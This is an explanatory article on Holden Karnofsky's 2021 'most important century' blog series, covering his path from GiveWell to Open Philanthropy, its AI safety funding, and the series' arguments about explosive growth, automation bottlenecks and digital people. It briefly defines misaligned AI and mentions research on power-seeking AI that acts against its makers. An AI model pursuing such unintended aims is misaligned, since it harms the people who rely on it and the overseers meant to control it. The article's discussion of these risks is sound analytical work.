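# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" Series: A Funder's Public Case for Taking Advanced AI Seriously

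## Who Holden Karnofsky was and why he wrote the series (2007–2021)

Holden Karnofsky published the "most important century" series on his personal blog, Cold Takes, between July and September 2021. He argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that a future most people would place thousands of years away might begin within decades. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker and the largest funder of AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Although the posts were personal writing, they also laid out the beliefs on which Open Philanthropy based a good deal of its grantmaking.

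Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of the series' first readers belonged to it. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. In an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with a podcast, Karnofsky said that most of the people anyone could help have not been born yet, so a longtermist funder judges a grant by how much it improves the whole future, while a global health funder would count years of healthy life. "Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that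 its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests.

### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky worked in finance and charity evaluation before he turned to AI. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell after trying to give away a few thousand dollars each while working at hedge funds. GiveWell recommends charities that can show strong evidence of helping people in poor countries, typically with things like malaria bed nets or deworming pills. Advisers to the rich generally begin by asking what the client cares about, but GiveWell's pitch was "We don't care about what you care about," as Karnofsky later paraphrased it.

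Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and Cari Tuna liked this a great deal. They had set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their wealth. GiveWell's founders met them in 2011, according to Karnofsky's *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012). Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had thought the meeting unimportant and had used it as a cover story for a trip to San Francisco, where he wanted to go on a date with Daniela Amodei, now his wife and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The donors told him they wanted to do the most good possible and had no cause of their own to push. GiveWell Labs followed, an attempt to give away $1 million as well as possible without GiveWell's usual criteria.

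GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which 80,000 Hours dates to 2014. Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the summer of 2021 it had recommended more than $1 billion in grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Good Ventures has the money but, as of 2025, no employees, and it relies on the research and recommendations of Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page from that year describes Tuna and Moskovitz as funding most of its grantmaking and most of its running costs. "Open Philanthropy's money" is therefore shorthand for a fortune that belongs mainly to this couple.

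### Who could approve a grant

A grant usually began with a program officer, an employee who knew one field well and heard of people worth funding or went looking for them. There was no standard application form. The officer would talk to a potential grantee and then seek permission from colleagues twice. The first permission allowed the officer to express "strong interest", so that nobody spent weeks preparing a proposal that had no chance. The second allowed the grant to go ahead and required the agreement of both Tuna, the president, and Karnofsky, the executive director. In an account of its process, Open Philanthropy defended requiring so few people's agreement, arguing that the fewer people who have to understand a case, the more a grant can rest on specialized knowledge and on bets that no outsider could easily check.

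As the organization grew, Karnofsky and Tuna gave its grantmaking officers a little more freedom. Under a "50/40/10 rule" that Open Philanthropy described in March 2017, the two had to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40 percent could go to grants they might not find convincing but could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10 percent at their own discretion, after some basic checks.

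In practice, a grant was decided when Karnofsky and Tuna agreed on it, though neither had the final say legally. Open Philanthropy only recommends most grants, and an outside body such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation then does the legal checks and gives formal approval. This second stage hardly ever changed the result. Open Philanthropy's *Grantmaking Process* reports that more than 98 percent of the roughly 200 grants staff conditionally approved in 2016 went through, and that the few exceptions were grants the grantees had asked to cancel or postpone.

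A month before the series began, Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Alexander Berger would share the top job with him. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice. Karnofsky kept AI and biosecurity, the research programme behind them, and "efforts to grow the number of people seeking to safeguard the long-run future", which also describes fairly well what the series went on to attempt. Both men reported to the board. An undated copy of the governance page on LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, lists the board's members as Moskovitz (chair), Tuna, Divesh Makan, Karnofsky and Berger, so both chief executives sat on the board that supervised them.

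### The sceptic of 2012

For the first several years of his career, people who worried about AI knew Karnofsky best for declining to fund them. He had first encountered their concerns in 2007. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He added that he did not consider the Singularity Institute, then the main charity in the area, a strong opportunity for a donor.

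He gave his reasons at length on May 11, 2012, on LessWrong, the forum where the Institute's supporters gathered. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) first restated the Institute's argument that someone might, within 20 to 100 years, build a machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine would have a utility function, a quantity it acts to maximize, and nobody could stop it from reshaping the world to that end. Nearly all such functions would be disastrous for people, so researchers had to work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" one.

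Karnofsky's first objection was that the plan would probably end in catastrophe even if the Institute produced a proof that its machine was Friendly and 100 brilliant people checked it. He put the chance above 90 percent because, by the Institute's own reasoning, one small error anywhere (in the values, their formal statement, or the machine's picture of the world) would be fatal, and there would be no chance to test the theory before everything depended on it.

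The second objection, which became the famous one, was that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It considers many routes, scores them and shows the user the best, but it does not drive the car. An agent would compute the best action and then carry it out. Nearly all software separates these two steps, so he saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not stop after the first and display its results for humans to use or ignore. He thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, and that the Institute was making the danger worse by focusing on agents. He also found the Institute poorly run, and he rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the Institute had only a tiny chance of being right.

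In the same post, though, he called reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) a "fairly promising" area for philanthropy and promised to look into it. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. Nine years later, Karnofsky credited Muehlhauser's reports, among others, with shaping the series.

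### How AI became a priority

Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of what he learned about experts. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had been bothered most by how few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about advanced AI. He had assumed that they had good but unstated reasons, and his best guess was that they were relying on the distinction between tools and agents. Then he got to know machine learning researchers, watched how they received *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people), and heard reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the experts had no unstated rebuttal and that no academic field was responsible for assessing the danger.

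This is a reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risk, though it is not, on its own, a reason to think the risk is large. But Karnofsky had also changed his attitude to arguments that are simple, have no visible flaw, reach strange conclusions and make people uncomfortable. He used to expect such arguments to fail under scrutiny, but now thought they deserved serious attention until somebody found the flaw. In the series, he asks readers to take roughly the same approach.

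Karnofsky wrote that his move from sceptic to advocate had been "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's taking up both AI risk and effective altruism organizations, and he thought it appropriate for a leader's views to shape the institution's priorities in this way. In the spring of 2016 he made AI risk an official priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He worried both about people misusing such systems and about accidents, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal in ways that its makers neither want nor notice in time. He thought the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was not high, but high enough to matter given the stakes. He also acknowledged that drawing attention to the risk could backfire by feeding crude media coverage and premature regulation.

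Part of the attraction was that AI safety had almost no other funders. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. A year later, Karnofsky knew of no private funder of similar size working on the risks, now that Elon Musk had turned his attention to the newly founded OpenAI. There seems to be no reliable figure for Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding in 2021. Karnofsky said that summer that the organization's longtermist side, which included biosecurity, gave away tens of millions of dollars. The nearest figure for AI safety alone is for 2023, when Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million, making it "probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world," according to a funding overview updated in January 2025 and quoted by Longterm Wiki.

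Funding has grown a great deal since then but remains concentrated. A rough public tally for 2025 lists about $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest grantmaker, and no more than $35 million from any other funder. Coefficient Giving's share is a little over 70 percent. That figure is approximate because the tally counts some money twice when one funder pays another, and omits both unannounced grants and AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Coefficient Giving evidently does not want to be so dominant. In October 2025, a month before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

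### The OpenAI grant and the people around it

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in this area went to OpenAI, a nonprofit founded in 2015 that was building the technology itself. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justifies the grant more by this partnership than by anything the money would buy. The staff reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that worked only on risk, and that it would be better to have influence inside it.

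In a footnote to that write-up, Open Philanthropy said it was wary of supplying too much of any one organization's budget, because the grantee would become "accountable primarily to us." The funder would then have to either give guidance that nobody else's guidance balanced or leave the grantee with practically no accountability. This concern did not apply to OpenAI, which had other sources of income, but Open Philanthropy conceded that it applied rather more to its other grantees in AI safety.

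The write-up ended with disclosures. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures, citing privacy, and removed most of the old ones. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, a few stayed up where people had already discussed them elsewhere or where they were important to understanding a grant, and the OpenAI disclosure is still there. It shows how small this field was in 2017. In 2021, Karnofsky included both advisers among the people he credited with his ideas.

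### The worldview investigations

By 2018 Open Philanthropy was making large decisions based on a view of the future that nobody had written down. To fix this, it began a research programme called the worldview investigations, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined at the start of 2019 and eventually led. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early meeting about the programme's purpose. The team wanted a thoughtful person who did *not* trust the staff or their advisers to be able to follow the reasoning, and then either be persuaded or point out the mistake. The model was GiveWell's published analyses of bed nets, which few donors read in full but anybody can spot-check. The staff knew that most of their audience would never check the reasoning about AI either, but they thought it healthy that somebody could.

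Their shorthand for the beliefs under test was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." *Soon* asks when transformative AI will arrive. *Fast* asks how abruptly AI will then go from useful to overwhelming, which researchers call take-off speed. *Big* concerns the size of the economic and social change, and *bad* the chance that it ends in catastrophe. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, Karnofsky named five finished reports as the groundwork for the series:

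| Report | Question | What it tries to estimate | Where the series draws on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith on brain computation | Soon | How much computing power would match a human brain | The post on biological anchors, as an input |
| Ajeya Cotra on biological anchors | Soon | When training a transformative system becomes affordable, by comparison with human and animal brains | The post on biological anchors, the main basis for Karnofsky's dates |
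| Tom Davidson on "semi-informative priors" | Soon | What to expect knowing little more than how much effort has gone into AI and will go into it | The post on the burden of proof |
| Tom Davidson on explosive growth | Big | Whether advanced AI could drive economic growth far above today's rates | The posts on growth and on AI that automates research |
| David Roodman on the human trajectory | Big | Where the curve of all economic history leads if one extends it | The posts on growth |

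All five belong under *soon* or *big*. Of the work that Carlsmith now lists under *fast* and *bad*, only his own report on power-seeking AI was in circulation when the series came out. So in 2021 a distrustful outsider could mainly check the claims about timing and scale. The claim that such systems might act against their makers, which is the reason to fund AI safety in particular, had much less support, and most of the series' argument for it comes from a single guest post by Cotra. Karnofsky more or less acknowledged this emphasis. Asked how his argument differed from *Superintelligence*, he answered that Bostrom's book was about what could happen eventually, and that much of his own effort went into showing that this was the century to expect it.

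### His reasons for writing

Until the research programme began, the reasoning behind the money was spread across informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and shared Google Docs, so a sceptic had nothing to examine. Explaining it in person did not work either, because there was too much of it. The reports made the reasoning public, but they were long and technical, and readers still had to work out how they fitted together. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this was "driving me crazy." He said he wrote the series, a good deal of it in his own time, so that people could read the argument from beginning to end in one place. He did not present it as part of a careful strategy.

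Karnofsky also had a more practical motive. He said that a shortage of people had by then replaced money as the main constraint on the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy. Few people shared its view of the world, and those who didn't found it hard to become grantees the staff would be excited to fund. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Karnofsky was writing down his views because he needed more people who thought as he did in order to find more good grants. Karnofsky agreed that this was part of his reason.

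Wiblin was not a neutral questioner. He called the series outstanding and disclosed to listeners that Open Philanthropy was among the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours. Still, Karnofsky's account of the research programme's purpose matches what Carlsmith recalled four years later. Karnofsky gives his motives more briefly on the series' Cold Takes home page, *The "most important century" blog post series*. He wanted to draw more attention to the idea, or else to "gain more opportunities to be criticized and change my mind." These aims are compatible, but they call for somewhat different writing. A reader looking for the flaw in a forecast needs the technical report, which shows its assumptions, and Karnofsky wrote the series because reports of that kind had not reached most people.

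His own past seems to have shaped the posts more than either aim did. He told Wiblin that for years people had urged him to switch from bed nets to AI alignment. He had answered that anyone who expects the most important event in history to happen in their own lifetime needs a very good argument. Much of the series responds to that objection, because he was trying to persuade the person he had been in 2012, or someone much like him.

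### The blog, the posts and their first readers

Karnofsky launched his blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021. He chose the name because he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them, and he promised in *First Post* (2021) that it would always be fine to read them later. AI was one of several subjects he planned to cover. He expected the "most important century" series to take about ten pieces, and he also planned series on whether life has improved over the centuries, whether innovation has gone wrong, how to decide what to believe, and utilitarian ethics.

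The series ran to eleven posts, plus a guest post by Cotra, at about one a week. The July posts are the strangest: *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, then *The Duplicator* and *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which consider what would follow if someone could copy minds. The August posts began with economic history in *This Can't Go On*, then covered the kind of AI that could restart accelerating growth, the burden of proof, and forecasting methods, ending with biological anchors. The September posts were a piece on where the experts stood, Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard, and two closing pieces about what to do, *How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century?* and *Call to Vigilance*. Karnofsky later released the series as audio, a printable PDF, and a Kindle book priced at 99 cents, the lowest the store allowed.

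Karnofsky's acknowledgements are unusually frank about his sources. "I have few-to-no claims to originality," he wrote on Cold Takes. Most of the claims came from the worldview reports and from years of discussion among effective altruists and rationalists, the overlapping community that had grown up around LessWrong. He named Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano as the nearest sources of much of his thinking, and Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, as general influences. The credit to Yudkowsky is a little surprising given Karnofsky's 2012 critique. Because the ideas had these shared origins, readers who met the same conclusions in several places and took this as independent confirmation were often hearing from people who had been talking to one another for a decade.

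Karnofsky's sister Daliya, his wife and Elie Hassenfeld read the earliest drafts, which he called the "least readable". Another ten people, including Berger, were what he called beta readers, and he particularly thanked them for telling him what did and didn't make sense to them.

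## The argument that the distant future could arrive quickly (July–August 2021)

Karnofsky used the first four posts of the series to argue that any technology able to do the work of human minds could make the distant future arrive much sooner. These posts contain hardly any detailed argument about AI, and he left the question of which technology might do this, and when, to later posts.

Karnofsky explains the title in the roadmap at the front of the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*. He thinks there is a good chance that this century's technologies will lead to a world where "humans as we know them" are no longer the main force. Whatever replaces them could then build very stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

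Between July 13 and August 3, 2021, Cold Takes carried Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, *The Duplicator*, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* with its companion *Digital People FAQ*, and *This Can't Go On*. Reduced to premises and conclusions, they run as follows:

| Post | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All Possible Views | People may eventually be able to settle the galaxy, and no other species seems to have done so | We live in an extraordinary era, whether settlement is 100 or 100,000 years away |
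| The Duplicator | People have ideas, ideas raise output, and output once raised the population; copying minds would restore that last link | Growth could accelerate beyond anything in history |
| Digital people | Minds that run as software seem possible, and their owners or makers could copy them, speed them up and control their surroundings | A strange, galaxy-wide and perhaps permanent civilization could follow |
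| This Can't Go On | Growth of 2 percent a year would outrun the galaxy's resources within 10,000 years, and growth has sped up over the long run | We should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse |

Of these, only the argument about copying minds explains why anything should happen quickly, and economists have concentrated on it.

### The galaxy timeline

In the first post, Karnofsky draws a timeline of the galaxy that runs from no life, to a species that builds computers and travels through space, to that species reaching the outer edge of the Milky Way. Reaching the edge would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast spacecraft today, and he suspects the real figure would be much lower. Since the universe is already almost 14 billion years old, we would be living at the very start of the short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly empty to full.

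Karnofsky knew his view sounded strange. For years he had thought that anyone who believed it was more likely to be deluded than right. But he argues that the alternatives are strange too. Someone might expect the same future to take another 500 years to arrive, or 100,000 years in which many civilizations fall and rise. On Karnofsky's chart, this person's timeline looks exactly like his own, because 100,000 years is less than a pixel wide.

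One could also deny that anyone will ever settle the galaxy. It may be impossible, people may not want to, humanity may destroy itself first, or hidden aliens may be ready to stop us. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined chance of more than 50 percent, though the post's confident title makes this easy to miss. He just doesn't think they are overwhelmingly likely. He also discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that our species has already got past the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would be strong evidence against his view, since whatever had kept those species from spreading would probably stop us too.

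The chart gives a person who expects settlement in 100,000 years a reason to call our era special. It gives them little reason to do anything differently this decade, and Karnofsky concedes that their view lacks the urgency of his. Nor does the strangeness of other views make his own more probable; it just makes it harder to dismiss his view for being strange. (Critics later complained that this cosmic material blurs the main claim about AI.)

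### Why growth of 2 percent a year has to end

Karnofsky gets from a special era to a special century with a calculation. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the recent pace of the richest countries, it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it is 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. The Milky Way has at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, an estimate that treats all its mass as hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy. Nobody could fetch more atoms from another galaxy, because reaching one would take longer than 8,200 years even at the speed of light.

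Karnofsky cites a similar calculation for energy from the blog Do the Math. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it rises about tenfold every century. After about 1,350 years people would need the sun's entire output, and about 1,100 years later, the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy.

Some readers thought the conclusion too obvious to need an argument. Others asked why value should be tied to atoms, since a better song doesn't need more atoms than a worse one. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replied that the second group was right in principle. If people discovered an experience that the market valued at 10⁸⁵ dollars, one person having it would make the economy large enough.

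To show what this would require, he imagines the best second of somebody's life and supposes that it is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a full year of such seconds, lived by one person for every atom in the galaxy. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would pass this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gets 9,150 because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the error changes the date by little more than a century.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better than that perfect year.

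He admits that this does not prove such growth impossible, but asks what reason anyone has to expect 10,000 more years of a trend that is only about 200 years old. In the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, he agreed that there should be better ways to estimate the limit than an intuitive judgement about economies per atom, and a commenter pointed to a paper that argues for more fundamental limits. Spreading to other galaxies doesn't help much in the long run, because the volume that travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds that.

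So growth at today's pace is temporary, and ours is very probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. But the calculation is equally consistent with an economy that slows gradually to a halt over the next 3,000 years and one that doubles every month and hits the limit within 20 years. Karnofsky thinks a gradual slowdown is not the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over thousands of years. Whether it will speed up again depends on what caused the earlier acceleration.

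### How copied minds would speed growth up

The Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, makes an identical copy of a boy who walks into it. Karnofsky supposes that anyone could use it to make any number of adult copies of themselves, with the same memories and skills, at a modest cost per copy. Some copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, while others could take up physics or computer science.

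That would make the economy more productive, but Karnofsky expects an explosion because of a feedback loop. In standard models, total output depends on the number of workers, on capital (machines, energy and so on), and on productivity, meaning how much a given amount of labor and capital can produce. People add to output both by working and by having ideas that raise productivity. Before modern times, extra output also led to extra people. DeLong (2026), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, describes how poor nutrition lowered fertility and made children more likely to die of ordinary infections, so the further living standards rose above subsistence, the faster the population grew. More people then had more ideas, which raised output again.

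This loop broke during the demographic transition of the last couple of centuries, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer. More output now raises living standards without adding many more people. People still have new ideas, but no longer at an ever faster rate, which produces the steady growth we are used to.

A Duplicator would restore the link between output and population, because output could be used to copy people directly. In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units in the first year, every 10 units are enough to make one copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 percent. The next year 110 people produce 115.5 units. Not much happens for a while, and then the numbers become too large for his spreadsheet to display. When he let the population grow at a fixed exponential rate instead, the numbers stayed small enough to display for about 1,000 years.

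Software that did the same mental work would have the same effect, as long as output could buy more of it. PASTA, Karnofsky's name for AI that automates all the human work behind science and technology, plays this role in the series. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the idea to AI research itself. Improvements that let AI run on less compute act as population growth, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers. If AI systems became smarter but still needed as much compute, the number of researchers would stay fixed, and in this model a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth.

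### A model that reaches infinity in 50 years

Two equations show how much difference the loop makes. Let Y be the size of the economy, starting at 1. Without the loop, it grows 2 percent a year: dY/dt = 0.02Y. With the loop, output also pays for the minds that have ideas, so the growth rate rises in proportion to Y, giving dY/dt = 0.02Y². The solution to this second equation is Y = 1/(1 − 0.02t), where t is time in years.

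| Year | Output at a steady 2 percent | Output with the loop | Annual growth rate with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | no finite value | no finite value |

The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and infinitely many fit into 50 years. A person in this economy would notice nothing very odd for the first couple of decades.

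No real economy could follow the curve to the end. Once output had grown about 9,000-fold, it would have to double again in a single day, and nobody can mine metal and build factories that fast. Even if they could, energy and matter would eventually run out. Karnofsky therefore treats infinite growth as a mathematical abstraction that stands for the fastest growth possible until the economy hits its limits. The height of those limits hardly affects the timing, because an economy in this model reaches 1,000 times its starting size in year 49.95 and any higher ceiling before year 50.

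The exponent matters much more. If ideas become somewhat harder to find as the economy advances, so that the equation is dY/dt = 0.02Y¹·⁵, the blow-up moves from year 50 to year 100. With an exponent of 1.1, it comes in year 500. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is a steady 2 percent a year, and below 1 the growth rate keeps falling.

### What economic history can support

Karnofsky's evidence that the loop once operated comes largely from David Roodman, who fitted a curve to thousands of years of world output and found that it implies infinite growth this century. The historical data behind that curve are poor. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned how well anyone can estimate growth rates for the distant past. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who appears to be Roodman conceded that, with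 data this bad, complex math may be no more enlightening than ordinary argument.

The main alternative is that history consists of separate "growth modes" (foraging, then farming, then industry), each much faster than the last. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky cites a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from such modes and found that the next might double the economy every two weeks or less. Karnofsky therefore thought his conclusions would hold under this view, though with weaker support. That seems fair, but three modes give only two transitions to extrapolate from, and he grants that there is no strong reason to expect a regular pattern.

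The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, criticized a simpler version of the historical argument. Davidson had reasoned that because growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, another tenfold rise to 30 percent could not be ruled out. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends entirely on the ancient figure. If growth had once been 0.03 percent, the same reasoning would allow for 300 percent. History clearly shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out 3 percent growth and would have been wrong. I think his reply is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent out of hand, which is all he claimed, but the case for expecting such growth still rests on the loop.

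### Ideas that get harder to find

The loop fails if each new idea takes more effort to find than the minds it funds can supply. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote to *The Duplicator*, citing a well-known paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites the same paper against forecasts of AI-driven growth, arguing that if research has been yielding less for the same money across many industries, the easy discoveries may already have been made, and progress from AI could slow.

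Researchers now try to measure this for AI itself by estimating r, the number of times a technology improves twofold when the total research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1, each round of progress provides more than enough automated research to produce the next, which corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the toy model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else became a bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

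These are uncertain estimates for one unusually fast-moving field. They suggest that AI could speed up AI research, but they don't show how much that would help medicine or house building.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Economists worry more about an economy in which machines do most things very well and a few things badly. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such productivity made corn cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. People now spend their money on things that have not become cheap, such as treating a broken limb. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, the tasks that improve most slowly increasingly limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

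Jones and Davidson disagreed about how tight the constraint is. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50 percent if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The gap comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the usual model, where all tasks start out equally important and AI takes over a share s of them, output rises to (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level. Davidson's σ of 2/3 gives a factor of 4, and Jones's figure would require a σ of about 0.37. Either way, the gain happens once, and growth then slows unless AI takes over more tasks.

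Recent work has mostly kept this framework. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up US growth, which has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. But he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these links. Conversable Economist reads his essay this way in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

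Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the idea. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving work to the faster-improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth. The paper's forecasts are much more modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites its figures of output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

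Yet the same model gives very different results when automation is faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the model's fastest scenario, enough to double the economy in under six years. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, largely because of earlier automation. The literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also includes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which data on past automation cannot settle.

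Physical work may be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a task that must expand or gain value without limit for output to grow without limit. If computing power is limited, people keep some of this work because automating it would take too much computing power. If computing power is unlimited, the paper's argument requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate, which is a demanding condition.

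Experiments are another constraint. Benjamin Jones remarks that if an AI system needs a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories, everyone will have to wait quite a while. Supporters of the explosion argument reply that AI research is different because AI agents can test software changes quickly and see which ones speed up their own progress. Even for AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgement, computing power for experiments and training, and data as inputs that could run short.

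Jones also expects pilots, doctors and the owners of outdated equipment to fight changes that would make their skills or property worthless. Davidson accepts that politics could delay growth significantly. He doubts the delay could be permanent, because a single region that allowed full automation would grow explosively, and others would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

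### The first weak point: full automation

Karnofsky accepted much of this within three months. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation* (October 2021), he named the bottleneck objection as the series' weakest point. The objection was that AI that did 99 percent of the work behind scientific progress might have far less effect than AI that did all of it. The less capable AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then wait for a regulator. He called this objection "about right as stated" and admitted that he had not shown how anyone could automate every step.

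If AI became infinitely productive at 99 percent of equally important tasks, the elasticity formula suggests that the remaining 1 percent could limit the rise in output to 10,000-fold with Davidson's σ, and to only about 15-fold with the value that Jones's figure implies. A 15-fold rise would be enormous, but still far from the limits of the galaxy.

Karnofsky replied that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to design and build better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and eventually space probes. These supply the energy, materials and computing power for more AI, so the loop could run within a few industries even if other work, such as hairdressing and the work of the courts, did not change. This narrows the problem considerably, but mining and manufacturing involve physical work that may resist automation. Karnofsky based his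 confidence partly on conversations with people he considered well informed, and he acknowledged that this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could take over.

### Digital people

Explosive growth alone would not make the future unrecognizable, since people could simply become very rich. Karnofsky used the idea of digital people to show how strange things might get. These are hypothetical conscious persons who exist as software, perhaps made by scanning and simulating a human brain. In his FAQ, Karnofsky compares them to the video game versions of the American football player Jerry Rice. Each edition imitates Rice more closely, and if the imitation kept improving until it joked with its children and filed its taxes just as Rice would, it would be a digital person.

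Digital people could do everything the Duplicator's copies could, and also run faster than humans, possibly thousands or millions of times faster. Karnofsky thinks they would transform social science. For example, someone who wondered whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years and report back. Digital people could live wherever a computer can run, which makes space much easier to settle. Whoever controlled their surroundings could free them from hunger and disease, or hold almost unlimited power over them.

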